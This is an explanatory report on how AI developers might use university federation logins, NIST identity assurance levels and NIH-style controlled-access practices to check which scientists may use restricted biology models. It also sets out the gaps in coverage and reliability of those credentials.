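# Academic and government digital credentials as a check on who uses scientific AI models

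## What an AI developer needs to know about a scientific user

Some AI companies restrict some of their models' abilities in biology, because help that speeds up vaccine research could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. They open the restricted part to scientists who pass an access check, which is whatever a developer requires of a user before opening a restricted model or a less filtered version of an ordinary one. A developer could gather all the evidence for this check itself, but universities, research databases and governments already issue digital credentials as evidence of who people are and where they work. Whether a developer can rely on those credentials depends on what it wants to find out about the user.

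Take a postdoctoral virologist who asks for a biology model with its usual refusals switched off. She wants to predict which mutations let a virus escape antibodies, which matters for vaccine design and would also interest someone building a weapon. Her application gives a name, a university email address and two lines about the project. The developer might ask:

1. Is this a real, identified person? An invented name can come with a working email address.
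2. Is it the same person as last time? She may pass every check in March and lend a colleague her password in April.
3. Does she belong to the named university today, and in what role? Postdoctoral contracts end, and a visiting student may have the same kind of address as a professor.
4. Does she work in a relevant field? The university also employs historians.
5. Does her nationality or a sanctions list bar her? Her publications have no bearing on this.
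6. Is there an approved project, and who answers for it? A grant or a laboratory head ties the request to work that somebody else has looked at.

A developer needs different sources to confirm a scientific user's identity and her research. A passport office can confirm her name and nationality but not what she studies, while the head of her laboratory knows her work but has probably never seen her passport. The practice of checking users for sanctions comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require firms to identify their clients. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same duty for companies that rent out large-scale computing power, so that they can block or flag sanctioned entities and anonymous users.

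Good answers to all six would still leave her intentions unknown. *BioTIER* (2026), which benchmarks whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists the difficulty of verifying intent, shared credentials and spoofing among the obstacles to tiered access. It also notes that neighbouring fields already verify users by institutional affiliation, while AI biosecurity has no systematic equivalent. A check can keep out people who cannot or will not identify themselves, and give the developer a name to follow up if something looks wrong.

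### Authentication, proofing, affiliation and authorisation

Four terms describe most of what happens between the application and the decision. People often treat them as the same thing, and a developer that does this will overestimate how much it knows about the user.

Authentication shows that the person logging in controls the account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidelines on online identity. Under its *Digital Identity Model*, a successful login shows only that the person has and controls the password, device or key tied to the account. NIST accepts anonymous or pseudonymous accounts where a service doesn't need to know who someone is, so a login can be very secure and reveal nothing about the person behind it.

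Identity proofing ties the account to a particular living person, usually by means of official documents. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a proofing service collect a person's name, date of birth and postal or digital address, and requires it to collect a government identifier such as a passport number. Employer and nationality are not on the list, though a service may collect more information after a privacy assessment. Someone with no scientific experience can therefore pass identity proofing.

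Affiliation is a person's current relationship to an institution, such as staff, student or member. The institution is the natural source for this information, which, unlike a date of birth, can become outdated. Affiliation also does not establish what the person has permission to do.

Authorisation is the decision to let someone in, and NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* leaves the details of that decision out of scope. *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation* describes an example from genomics, a service for sensitive datasets run by ELIXIR, a European infrastructure for life-science data. The principal investigator applies on behalf of everyone on the project and commits to the licence terms. A committee appointed by the dataset's owner then decides, and until it approves the application, even a researcher with a valid login and a genuine post has no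 access. The owner can revoke access later.

*Registered access* describes a lighter way to authorise people, by admitting whole categories of users, such as researchers and clinicians, without reviewing each request. Users qualify largely through the information they enter at registration and a statement they agree to. This saves the committee a great deal of work, but the check is only as reliable as the verification of those entries.

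### How one organisation vouches to another

Suppose the developer lets the virologist log in through her university. The university is then the identity provider, the organisation that logs her in and vouches for facts about her. The developer is the relying party, the service that accepts the university's statement. The two have agreed terms and exchanged cryptographic keys beforehand, either directly or through a federation that both have joined. NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs* lays out the exchange, which in outline runs like this:

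1. She picks her university on the developer's login page. The developer's server sends the university a request containing the developer's identifier and a random number for one-time use.
2. The university logs her in by its own method. The developer never sees her password.
3. The university's server writes a short statement, known as an assertion. It names the university as issuer and the developer as recipient, and gives the time of issue, an expiry time, the time of her last login and a unique serial number. It can also carry attributes, meaning single facts about her such as her email address or role.
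4. The server signs the statement with a private key that only the university holds.
5. The statement travels to the developer through her browser or over a direct connection between the two servers. NIST prefers the direct route, which gives attackers fewer chances to capture the statement.
6. The developer's server checks the signature against the university's public key. It also confirms that the statement comes from the expected university, names this developer, has not expired, contains the random number from the request, meets the agreed level of assurance and has not arrived before. If everything matches, the server opens a session.

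Verifying the signature is the developer's most important check. NIST's *C.3 Guidance for Relying Parties* explains that skipping it lets attackers forge a statement or alter a genuine one. A valid signature proves only that the university made the statement and that nobody changed it on the way. If the university's records still list someone who has left, the signed statement will contain the same error.

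Timing is a bigger weakness than forgery. The statement may be valid for only a few minutes, but the developer decides how long the session it opens will last, and NIST notes that the session usually lasts much longer than the statement. When a university closes an account, the developer is not automatically told. NIST requires the identity provider to send a signal if it supplies account data in bulk, or if it closed the account over suspicious or fraudulent activity and its agreement with the developer calls for such notice. In other cases, such as when a contract runs out, NIST only recommends the signal. For services that never receive such signals, NIST suggests closing accounts after a period of disuse, and gives 120 days as an example for a service that people visit weekly. That is a long time to leave a restricted biology model open to a former employee. A developer that needs to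 know whether a user still works at the university has to ask for a fresh university login often.

The same exchange helps a developer recognise a returning user, because the statement normally carries an identifier that stays the same from one session to the next. NIST also describes a privacy feature in which the identity provider gives each service a different identifier for the same person, so that services cannot link her accounts by comparing identifiers. With this feature, a developer that bans a user could not warn a competitor by passing on the identifier alone.

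Many scientists reach models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests without a login page. NIST states that its guidelines do not explicitly address API access on a person's behalf. If a virologist pastes her access key into a shared laboratory script, the key will work for anyone who runs the script, however carefully her university checked her identity when she logged in.

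### NIST's identity assurance levels

"A real, identified person" can mean someone who entered a code sent by text message or someone whose face a trained official compared with a passport. NIST grades the strength of identity checks in three identity assurance levels (IALs), which Temoshok and colleagues revised in July 2025. The rules bind US federal agencies, and private companies may adopt them.

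The levels depend on a ranking of identity evidence. Student and company identity cards, phone accounts and bank accounts are "fair" evidence. A physical driving licence is "strong". Passports with a readable chip, mobile driving licences and the European digital identity wallet are "superior", because a computer can verify the issuer's digital signature on them. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* then sets the following conditions.

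| Level | Evidence | How the check works | Intended to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proofing | None | Nobody links the account to a real person | Nothing |
| IAL1 | One item of any grade; a fair item must carry a portrait or other biometric, or allow digital validation | Online or on site, with or without staff; the applicant shows ownership, for example by returning a code sent to a validated address | Automated mass enrolment, made-up identities |
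| IAL2 | One superior item, two strong items, or one strong and one fair | Online or on site; stricter proof of ownership, such as a face match, a comparison by trained staff or a code posted to a confirmed home address | Stolen documents, basic forgeries, targeted impersonation |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | On site only, with a trained agent in the room or on video at a kiosk that the provider controls; the provider takes and keeps a biometric sample | Advanced forgery, later denial by the user |

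At every level, the provider must also validate the core facts, either against a reliable source or, if the document allows it, by checking the issuer's digital signature.

A university card on its own can therefore support IAL1 but not IAL2. A foreign virologist's e-passport satisfies the evidence rule for IAL2 by itself if the provider verifies the signature on the chip. She would still have to show that the passport is hers, for instance through a face comparison. NIST changed the meaning of IAL1 in the current edition. The 2017 edition required no identity proofing at that level, so an older IAL1 label may not mean that anyone checked the user's identity.

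A higher identity assurance level (IAL) makes impersonation harder. At IAL3 the developer would know with great confidence who is asking, but would have no better idea whether she is a virologist.

### The NTI framework: matching checks to risk

How much a developer should ask users for depends on what the model can do. The most detailed public scheme comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools trained on biological data into four risk levels and varies the demands on users accordingly. The demands are one step lower if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets users query it through an API than if users can download the full model, including its weights (the learned numbers that hold its abilities).

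| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
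| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on how variants behave | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason for access |

A tool moves to a higher level if it draws on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello did not write the scheme for general chatbots, so a company that removes the biology filters from one would have to judge the chatbot's level itself.

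To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user must pass an automated check of an email address or phone number and show a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in scientific AI models. The user can show this link with, for example, an institutional email address or a reasonable explanation. If the institution is unfamiliar, the developer looks for a website or other public trace of it.

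The developer checks identity more strictly for users who must also give a reason for access, by phone, video call or government document. It looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community: publications, conference attendance, an entry in the researcher registry ORCID, or an employer with a relevant mission. It also asks for training in preventing misuse, where available. For the highest level of access, the developer examines grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or contacts a second person at the institution who knows the user's plans.

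If the virologist's model is at level 4, she could use a hosted version once the developer had confirmed her identity and scientific standing. She would also need the project papers to download the model.

Of the six questions, these checks address affiliation before identity proofing, so at the lowest restricted tier a university email address can be enough, without a passport check. The list includes no check of nationality or sanctions, and none that the person using the account is the one who applied for it. The call to a colleague comes closest to establishing who is responsible for the work, but it falls short of proposals under which an institution would formally vouch for its own researchers. Companies that sell synthetic DNA go further for risky orders. According to Carter and Butchello, they often ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its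 biosafety officer.

The framework draws on six interviews with people who had run or considered managed access, fifteen other expert interviews, and a workshop in September 2025. These sources are good evidence of what practitioners find workable, but Carter and Butchello did not test the checks against impostors. They describe the details as guidance that developers should adapt.

The interviewees worried a good deal about how checks would affect honest users. The usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South, and one interviewee wanted a human, rather than an automatic rule, to decide each case. Another said some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

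### Why the checks depend on hosting

Identity checks are useful only while the developer can still withhold access to the model. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the check, watch for unusual patterns of queries, ask a heavy user for more evidence, and close her account when the university reports that she has left. With a downloaded model, the developer can check the user only once, before the download. Afterwards she can run the model on her own machines, retrain it, remove any built-in safeguards and pass it to people whom nobody has checked, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

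Google DeepMind provides two forms of access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Carter and Butchello report that anyone can use a hosted version, while users who demonstrate an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. The company cannot withdraw the weights after download, but it grants them based on affiliation, the fact about a user that is most likely to change.

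Carter and Butchello want licences at levels 3 and 4 to forbid further sharing, but a licence works only on people who respect it or fear a lawsuit. A stronger option is to let approved users work with the weights inside a protected system that blocks export. Withholding only the weights may not be enough, because a skilled group with enough computing power can train an equivalent model if the code and training data are public.

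*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding legal regime that requires users to be verified before they can access models, and notes that the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI partly exempt openly released ones. The decision whether to release a model openly then determines whether anyone can enforce safeguards on it later.

University incentives favour open release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary on the NTI framework by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, says that those committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would not see a managed release as a comparable contribution. A laboratory that hosts its model also has to pay to run it for years.

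## InCommon and eduGAIN: logging in through a university

A developer that hosts its own model can ask the virologist to log in through her university, and can check at each login whether the university still lists her. Universities already provide such logins for thousands of outside services. According to InCommon, an American researcher can use her campus username and password to reach national computing centres, the physics laboratory CERN and grant administration at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

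These logins depend on identity federations, groups of organisations that accept one another's logins under common rules. InCommon is the federation for research and education in the United States. eduGAIN links it to its counterparts abroad, so a virologist in Munich can log in to an American service with her university account. A developer that joins one federation can in principle accept logins from thousands of universities without building a separate connection to each.

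### Who runs the federations and how large they are

InCommon is a company whose only member is Internet2, a non-profit that runs a high-speed network for US universities (InCommon, 2018). A steering committee sets the rules and Internet2's staff do the daily work. InCommon has more than 1,000 participants, according to Internet2's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), but many are companies that sell services to universities. On its page for researchers, InCommon puts the number of US universities and research organisations at a little over 600.

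GÉANT, the association of Europe's national research networks, operates eduGAIN, which collects technical details of universities and services from each national federation, checks their format and passes them on to the other federations. It does not log users in itself. According to GÉANT's fifteenth-anniversary history, *eduGAIN*, the service opened in April 2011 with the German and Spanish federations, expanded beyond Europe a year later when Canada and Brazil joined, and now has 84 member federations. Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues (2026), in *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator*, counted 6,202 identity providers and 3,906 services across 83 federations at the end of 2025.

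### One login, step by step

A federation replaces hundreds of separate agreements and key exchanges with one shared, signed directory. The login itself is the usual exchange of a signed statement, in a standard format named SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language). Through InCommon it runs roughly like this:

1. Long before the virologist logs in, her university and the developer register their servers with InCommon. Each entry, the server's metadata, gives its web addresses, its public certificate and the people to contact. A university also registers its scopes, the internet domains on whose behalf it may make statements. InCommon verifies the identity of the executive and the administrator who act for each member, then signs the metadata and publishes it.
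2. Both servers download the metadata regularly. The developer now has the public certificate of every university in the federation and, through eduGAIN, of many universities abroad.
3. The virologist chooses to log in through her institution. A discovery page lists the identity providers, and she picks her own.
4. She logs in on the university's own page, with a second factor if the university asks for one.
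5. The university's server looks up which attributes it releases to this developer and returns them in a signed SAML reply.
6. The developer's server checks the signature against the certificate in the metadata. It also checks that the domain in each attribute is one that this university registered.

The domain check in step 6 is easy to overlook. In *Deployment Guidance for REFEDS * Access Entity Categories for InCommon Federation Participants*, Boomer, Bush and colleagues (2024) give the example that the University of Texas cannot make claims on behalf of Oxford. A developer that checked only the signature would accept such a claim, because the signature would be genuine.

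The developer also relies on the federation to admit only real institutions. InCommon (2023) requires a college to be accredited by a body that the US Department of Education recognises. This saves the developer from doing the checks that Carter and Butchello suggest for unfamiliar institutions, such as looking for a website. But other federations set their own admission rules, and a developer that accepts every eduGAIN login depends on all of those rules.

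GÉANT calls SAML a legacy technology that is no longer being developed, and in July 2025 it began a pilot of a successor, OpenID Federation. InCommon is one of twelve federations taking part, and Internet2 (2026) opened a consultation on the new standard in May. A developer that builds a university login now will probably need to support both standards for some years.

### What a postdoc's login can carry

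Suppose the virologist, Ana Ruiz, works at a university with the domain example.edu. Her university releases the fullest standard set of attributes, which comes from REFEDS, the international group where federations agree on common specifications. The developer might receive the following.

| Attribute | Example | What the developer may infer | What it may not infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home organisation | example.edu | The university with this domain vouches for the login | Which department or, in a shared system, always which campus |
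| Scoped affiliation | member@example.edu, employee@example.edu, staff@example.edu | The university's records list her as an employee | That she is a scientist or has an approved project |
| Persistent identifier | k7m2q9x4@example.edu | This is the same account as last time | That the same person is using it |
| Name | Ana Ruiz | The name she goes by at the university | The name in her passport |
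| Email | ana.ruiz@example.edu | Where to write to her | That the address is hers alone, or permanent |
| Assurance | A code from the REFEDS assurance framework | How thoroughly the university checked her identity, if it states a level | Any particular level, if the university sends only the general code |

None of these attributes covers her field, nationality or project, and none has a value for "postdoc". One university may list postdocs as staff and another as faculty, and a third may not count a fellow with outside funding as an employee.

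An institutional email address deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Carter and Butchello accept one as a sign of legitimacy, but Boomer and colleagues advise services to use it only for contacting people. Universities often reassign the addresses of people who have left. Some let people register an outside address, as more than 60% of students do at one of the largest universities on the US West Coast. Family members may share an address. Some universities never confirm that a person controls the address on record, so a user could enter a colleague's. A developer can deal with this last problem by sending a code to the address, but cannot tell from this whether the mailbox belonged to someone else last year.

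Boomer and colleagues observe that very few applications need a legal name and that preferred names usually work better. A preferred name suits a discussion forum, but a developer that compares it with a passport or a sanctions list may fail to match an honest user, or miss someone whose legal name is on the list.

The persistent identifier is the most useful item for recognising a returning user. Under the current standard, it should stay the same when she changes her name or email address. But it lasts only as long as her post, so if she moves to another university, she will get a new one. A ban on her old account will then not apply to her new account unless the developer has some other way to connect the two.

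### How broad "member" and "affiliate" are

The affiliation values come from eduPerson, a shared vocabulary for describing people at universities. Internet2 lists the eight permitted values: faculty, student, staff, alum, member, affiliate, employee and library-walk-in. One person can have several, and the sample login on the same page has four: member, faculty, employee and alum. The scoped version adds the domain, as in "member@example.edu" in the table.

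"Member" covers faculty, staff, students and anyone else with the basic privileges of the university community, such as a library account. "Affiliate" covers people with a definable link to the university that no other value describes. Boomer and colleagues give event volunteers, parents of students, guests and external auditors as typical examples. Each university decides which values to assign to which people.

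Illinois State University's *eduPerson Primary Affiliation* lists retirees, pupils at the university's own schools, and "grace" employees and students among the people whose main label is "member". The "grace" group are presumably people who have left but whose accounts are still open. "Affiliate" includes guests, sponsored accounts and prospective students. In Norway, where the federation also serves schools, Feide's *eduPersonAffiliation* assigns every pupil the values "member" and "student", so a pupil there and a professor of virology both log in as "member".

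A developer could require "faculty" or "employee" instead. This would keep out the schoolchildren and the retirees, but also many doctoral students who do much of the work in a laboratory and visiting scientists listed as affiliates. It would still let in employees who don't do research, such as accountants. The vocabulary has no better value, although REFEDS has received requests over the years to add others, such as "contractor".

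REFEDS's *Personalized Access Entity Category* (2021) says that using attributes like these to decide who gets in "inevitably denies access to authorized users and permits access to unauthorized users". A few wrong admissions do little harm to a journal publisher, but they might matter a great deal for a model that could help someone alter a pathogen. Affiliation can therefore serve as one condition for access to such a model, but not the only one.

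### Why many universities release so little

Many logins carry far less information than Ana Ruiz's in the table, because each university decides what to send to each service. Kremers and colleagues call attribute release one of the biggest barriers for services. Names and email addresses are personal data, and a university that sends them to the wrong company may be held responsible. No campus office can review all of the nearly 4,000 services in eduGAIN, so the cautious default is to send nothing that identifies anyone.

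To assign a service to an entity category, a federation checks that the service meets published criteria and labels it in the metadata. Universities can then release a fixed set of attributes to every service with that label. According to REFEDS's *Categories in Use*, the original purpose was to spare universities a detailed review of each service.

The most established category is Research and Scholarship. REFEDS's *Research and Scholarship Entity Category* (2014) opens it to services that at least partly support research interaction, collaboration or management, such as wikis and grant-management tools. A university that supports the category releases a name, an email address and a persistent identifier without anyone on campus approving the service. Releasing affiliation, the attribute an AI developer would want most, is optional.

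REFEDS has since written three more categories, last revised in 2023. InCommon plans for its Research and Scholarship services to move to one of these, Personalized Access.

| | Research and Scholarship | Personalized | Pseudonymous | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Same for all services | Same for all services | Different for each service | None |
| Name and email | Yes | Yes | No | No |
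| Affiliation | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Home organisation | Not in the set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identity assurance | Not in the set | Yes | Yes | No |

The newer categories would suit an AI developer better, since all three include affiliation. Few universities support them yet, and Kremers and colleagues describe adoption as in its very early stages. Even the older category was supported by only 2,125 identity providers, about a third of the total, at the end of 2025. A supporting university also only has to release the attributes for "a significant subset" of its users, so a researcher's login may still not include a name.

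### Pseudonyms or names

Pseudonymous Access gives each user a different identifier at every service, like the privacy feature that NIST describes. A developer can recognise the virologist when she returns and save her settings, but cannot combine its records with a publisher's to build a profile of her.

Libraries have long wanted this protection for readers, and the case for it is stronger with AI models. A virologist's questions to a model can reveal an unpublished idea or a politically unpopular line of work. A developer that never receives her name cannot lose it in a data breach or hand it over under a court order.

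The argument for using real names is that someone may need to act on them. If a user starts asking how to make a virus spread more easily, the developer will want to know who that user is. The developer can't usefully share a pseudonym with other developers or check it against a list of publications or sanctions.

The university generated the pseudonym, so it can normally trace the pseudonym back to an account. The developer could therefore let the virologist work under the pseudonym and ask the university for her name only after a serious incident. This looks adequate for hosted models that Carter and Butchello place at medium risk, because the login would supply the link to an institution and the developer could collect an email address or phone number itself. At the highest risk level, publications count as evidence, so the developer needs a name from the start.

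The arrangement works only if someone at the university responds when the developer contacts it. A university may respond quickly to a report of a stolen password but may want legal advice before identifying a professor because of questions she asked an AI model.

### Baseline Expectations and Sirtfi

InCommon's members must meet minimum requirements called the Baseline Expectations, which have separate lists for identity providers, services and the federation itself. Under InCommon's operating practices, universities are expected to supply accurate attributes, and the services that receive them are expected to protect the data and respect any privacy restrictions. A member that believes another is breaking the rules can raise it through a dispute process.

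The Baseline Expectations include Sirtfi, the Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity. Internet2 describes it as a way for universities and services to communicate and coordinate when something goes wrong. If a thief used the virologist's password to reach a biology model, the developer would have a security contact at her university, and the university could warn the developer. More than a dozen university, federation and government teams practiced responding to such incidents in November 2025.

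Members declare their own compliance with Sirtfi in their metadata, without an audit. InCommon has also enforced the requirement leniently. In a November 2022 review, it found 92 services and 3 identity providers that lacked only the Sirtfi declaration, and the reviewers recommended keeping them in the federation to avoid interrupting users. This leniency seems to have worked, since almost every InCommon member now makes the declaration. Adoption elsewhere is very uneven, according to figures that eduGAIN (2025) compiled in October.

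| Federation | Identity providers in eduGAIN | Share declaring Sirtfi |
|---|---|---|
| InCommon (United States) | 580 | 99% |
| UK federation | 694 | 5% |
| CARSI (China) | 655 | 0.2% |
| DFN-AAI (Germany) | 370 | 16% |
| CAFe (Brazil) | 305 | 2% |
| SURFconext (Netherlands) | 193 | 100% |
| All of eduGAIN | 6,194 | 23% |

A developer cannot tell from the metadata whether a British university without the declaration has a good security team, and only 35% of identity providers across eduGAIN list a security contact. Outside the United States and a few other countries, this is a serious gap for a plan that lets users stay pseudonymous until there is an incident.

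The rules also leave the quality of staff records largely to each university. Boomer and colleagues note that if a campus's policy is ambiguous about who counts as a student or employee, the attributes it sends will be ambiguous too.

### Whether an AI company can join

A commercial AI company can join InCommon as a "sponsored partner", and a large one could easily meet the requirements. It needs a letter from a participating university or research organisation. InCommon's sample letter is three sentences long, and InCommon calls sponsorship "a very, very lightweight process". The company then pays a registration fee of $700, according to InCommon, and an annual fee that depends on its revenue.

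Membership does not entitle the company to any attributes. To receive names and email addresses automatically, it would have to qualify for Research and Scholarship, which InCommon also requires for Personalized Access. InCommon judges each application, and the company could argue that a model for vaccine design enhances research, as the criteria require. But REFEDS excludes services that provide access to licensed content such as electronic journals, and a paid subscription to a model looks much like a journal subscription. A separate service for vetted biologists would probably have a better chance than a general chatbot that biologists also use.

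If the application failed, the company could still register for Pseudonymous Access, which InCommon opens to any service. Universities that support this category would send it the user's home organisation, affiliation and a stable pseudonym. For an access check, this is arguably more useful than a name without an affiliation. The remaining option is to ask each university separately for attributes, which is the work federations exist to avoid.

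Foreign universities may be harder to reach. Kremers and colleagues report that the Italian federation, IDEM, announced it would filter all commercial services out of its eduGAIN feed, though the title of IDEM's notice mentions only services that verify student status. The measure steered at least one large student-discount marketplace towards InAcademia, a separate GÉANT service that companies can pay to use.

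InAcademia logs a user in through her university and confirms to a company that she is a student or a member of staff or faculty, while limiting the personal information it passes on. It handled 957,000 checks in October 2025 but had only eight commercial customers at the end of that year. Thirteen federations take part, almost all of them European, and InCommon is not one of them. A developer could use InAcademia to confirm an academic affiliation in Germany or Spain without negotiating over which user data is released. But it was built for online shops, where a mistaken confirmation gives someone a discount they don't qualify for.

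### A campus contract is a different thing

The virologist may already have an AI account through her university, if it has bought a vendor's product for staff and students and connected it to the campus login. She would see the same login page as with federation, and the underlying messages may be identical. InCommon (2025) tells universities in a slide deck that anyone with single sign-on is already using a form of federation, and that InCommon merely extends it across organisations.

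A campus contract and a federation login differ in who decides on access. Under a campus contract, the university agrees terms with the vendor, pays, and chooses who gets an account. With a federation login, the researcher can sign up herself, and the developer decides whether to give her access. The developer and her university have no contract beyond the federation's own agreement.

A developer should not treat a campus account as evidence of scientific standing. Site licences commonly cover everyone affiliated with an institution, as Boomer and colleagues point out, so the same licence may cover a first-year history student and a virologist.

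A contract does let the university and the developer agree on a more specific check than affiliation. eduPerson includes an attribute for explicit permissions, called the entitlement, which Boomer and colleagues recommend wherever affiliation is too coarse. A university could send a particular entitlement only for people whom its biosafety office has approved for a restricted model. The developer would then have information about the project and who is responsible for it, which a standard federation login doesn't provide. But someone on campus would have to keep the list of approved people up to date, and Boomer and colleagues warn that entitlements are generally hard to automate. Large research universities could probably manage this, but a small college with two biologists might not think it worth the effort.

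### Who has no university login to offer

Small colleges can join InCommon if they are accredited, but many have not. The United States has several thousand degree-granting colleges, while eduGAIN includes 580 InCommon identity providers. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because some state systems run one login for several campuses.

InCommon's eligibility rules are narrower for hospitals and research institutes outside universities. InCommon defines a research organisation as a laboratory, facility or centre that is related to a particular federal research agency and appears on an official government list. A hospital that does not fit this definition needs a sponsor, although doctors who also hold a university post can use their university login.

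Few companies act as identity providers, even though they do a good deal of vaccine and drug research. InCommon's rules allow a sponsored partner to log in its own employees as well as offer a service, so a biotechnology firm could in theory take part. But the sponsored partner category exists mainly for suppliers to universities, and a firm's scientists have little to gain from it until services they want accept the login.

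Independent researchers have no institution to log them in. Informal groups have a similar problem. The Open Science Grid, a consortium that shares computing power among more than 70 institutions, could not join InCommon because it is not a legal entity and cannot sign the agreement. According to InCommon, the consortium went through an intermediary instead, and members without a campus login use ORCID, Google or similar accounts.

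The largest gap is coverage by country. There are 84 federations for nearly 200 countries, though a few federations serve more than one. Federations from Burkina Faso, Ghana, Malawi, Tanzania and Togo joined eduGAIN in 2025. Having a federation does not guarantee that a country's universities are in it. In October 2025 the Nigerian federation listed one identity provider, Thailand's two, Ukraine's three, Pakistan's seven and Kenya's eight.

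The number of identity providers in a federation does not by itself show how many researchers can log in. Norway's federation, like Nigeria's, lists only one, because a central service handles logins for the whole country, while Uganda's lists 296. Nigeria has well over a hundred universities and no such central login in the data, so its single entry most likely means that nearly all researchers are left out. A developer that accepted only university logins would turn away legitimate researchers, such as a virologist in Kano working on Lassa fever.

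## NIH's login for controlled research data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has spent years trying to get more from university logins than most services require. It keeps genetic and medical data about research participants in controlled-access repositories, which are open only to researchers whose applications it has approved. *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* (Jacobs, 2026) puts their number at more than 40. NIH faces much the same problem as an AI developer with a restricted biology model, because both have to let in ordinary scientists without letting in everyone else.

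NIH first agreed to accept InCommon logins in August 2007, before the stricter requirements existed. The agreement covered 60 colleges and universities and fairly harmless material, such as training and mentoring (McCloskey, 2007, *NIH, Higher Ed Group Sign ID Management Agreement*).

### What NIH asked for, and when

In autumn 2020, NIH told universities that it would add requirements for their logins. *InCommon Members Support NIH Security Measures* (Barton, 2021) lists three: basic information about the user, multi-factor login (a second proof, such as a code or hardware key, on top of the password) and a statement of how well the university had checked the user's identity. NIH decided to apply these service by service, and InCommon's *A Roadmap to Be NIH Ready* gives the rules for three kinds of service.

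| NIH service | Basic information | Multi-factor login | Identity assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed accounts and related tools | Required | Not required | Not required |
| eRA, the system for managing NIH grants | Required | Required | Not required |
| Controlled-access repositories | Required | Required | Highest grade only |

The basic information about a user is a name, email address and identifier, together called the Research and Scholarship set. NIH already required this set by April 2021, according to InCommon's *Updates on NIH Identity Requirements and Plans* (2021). NIH's *Security Requirements FAQs* adds the name of the user's organisation. The list does not include the user's role, so from the login alone NIH learns that a user has an account at a university but not whether the user is a virologist or a librarian.

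Multi-factor login became compulsory for eRA on 15 September 2021. Identity assurance has taken far longer. In November 2021, Barton gave planned starting dates of June 2022 for the easiest level and December 2022 for the harder ones, but by April 2023 NIH had no specific deadline. NIH (2025) then gave its repositories until 25 February 2026 to adopt new security standards, which include identity proofing, though Jacobs's briefing two months after that date gives the deadline as 1 April. West and Lewis (2026), in *Internet2 Helping Campuses with Identity Proofing*, report that universities must have verified the identities of researchers who use the repositories by January 2027. That is four years later than NIH first planned.

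Under NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025), each repository should eventually connect to the Researcher Auth Service (RAS), NIH's common login for research data, and require multi-factor login and identity proofing at NIST's IAL2. Until a repository connects, it may accept IAL1 with an extra safeguard. It can check that the applicant and the university official who signs for her both use the university's email domain, or ask for a document signed with the university's digital certificate. Staff can also look up the applicant's papers in PubMed. These checks, which NIH treats as a stopgap, are close to those Carter and Butchello propose for biological AI models.

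### The REFEDS Assurance Framework

NIH uses the REFEDS Assurance Framework, which REFEDS (2023) last revised in December 2023, to learn how well a university has verified the identity of the person logging in. The university adds short codes to the login, each representing a separate claim about that person. It can send codes indicating higher assurance for a professor whose passport it has inspected than for a student who enrolled online.

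By sending one of the codes, the university promises that the identifier belongs to a single living person, that the university can contact her while the identifier is in use, and that it will never reassign the identifier. A shared laboratory account doesn't qualify. The framework's rules are looser for a common type of identifier that resembles an email address, which is the type on NIH's list. A university may declare that it reassigns these after a gap of at least a year, and REFEDS then suggests that services close any account that has been idle for that long.

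Other codes state how the university checked her identity. There are three grades, plus a separate claim called local-enterprise.

| Code | What the university has done | Outside standards that qualify, according to REFEDS |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Checked that she is a person and controls an email address, phone number or similar; her name is only her own claim | NIST IAL1 (2017 edition), if the university also checks that she is a person |
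| Medium | Seen valid, nationally recognised evidence of identity, or a vouch from an authority it recognises, that appears genuine and appears to be hers | "Low" under eIDAS, the EU's electronic identity rules |
| High | Also checked any security features and confirmed with a trusted source that the identity exists; handed any new login device or password only to her | NIST IAL2 or IAL3 (2017 edition); eIDAS "substantial" or "high" |
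| Local-enterprise | Decided that its checks are good enough for its own critical systems, such as those holding staff or student records | None |

Someone proofed at NIST's IAL2 qualifies for REFEDS "high", but REFEDS does not promise that someone graded "high" meets IAL2, and InCommon calls the two only "comparable". A driving licence confirmed by a trusted source appears to be enough for "high", while the current IAL2 would also require a second item. The REFEDS framework also lets a person who already holds the "high" grade vouch for somebody else's identity. REFEDS mapped its grades to the 2017 edition of NIST's guidelines, so its table does not cover the stricter IAL1 that NIST introduced in 2025.

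Local-enterprise is the easy option, and NIH originally planned to begin with it. But a university may accept loose checks on its own systems because it bears the losses itself, so its use of those checks is weak evidence to an AI developer that they are adequate for a restricted model.

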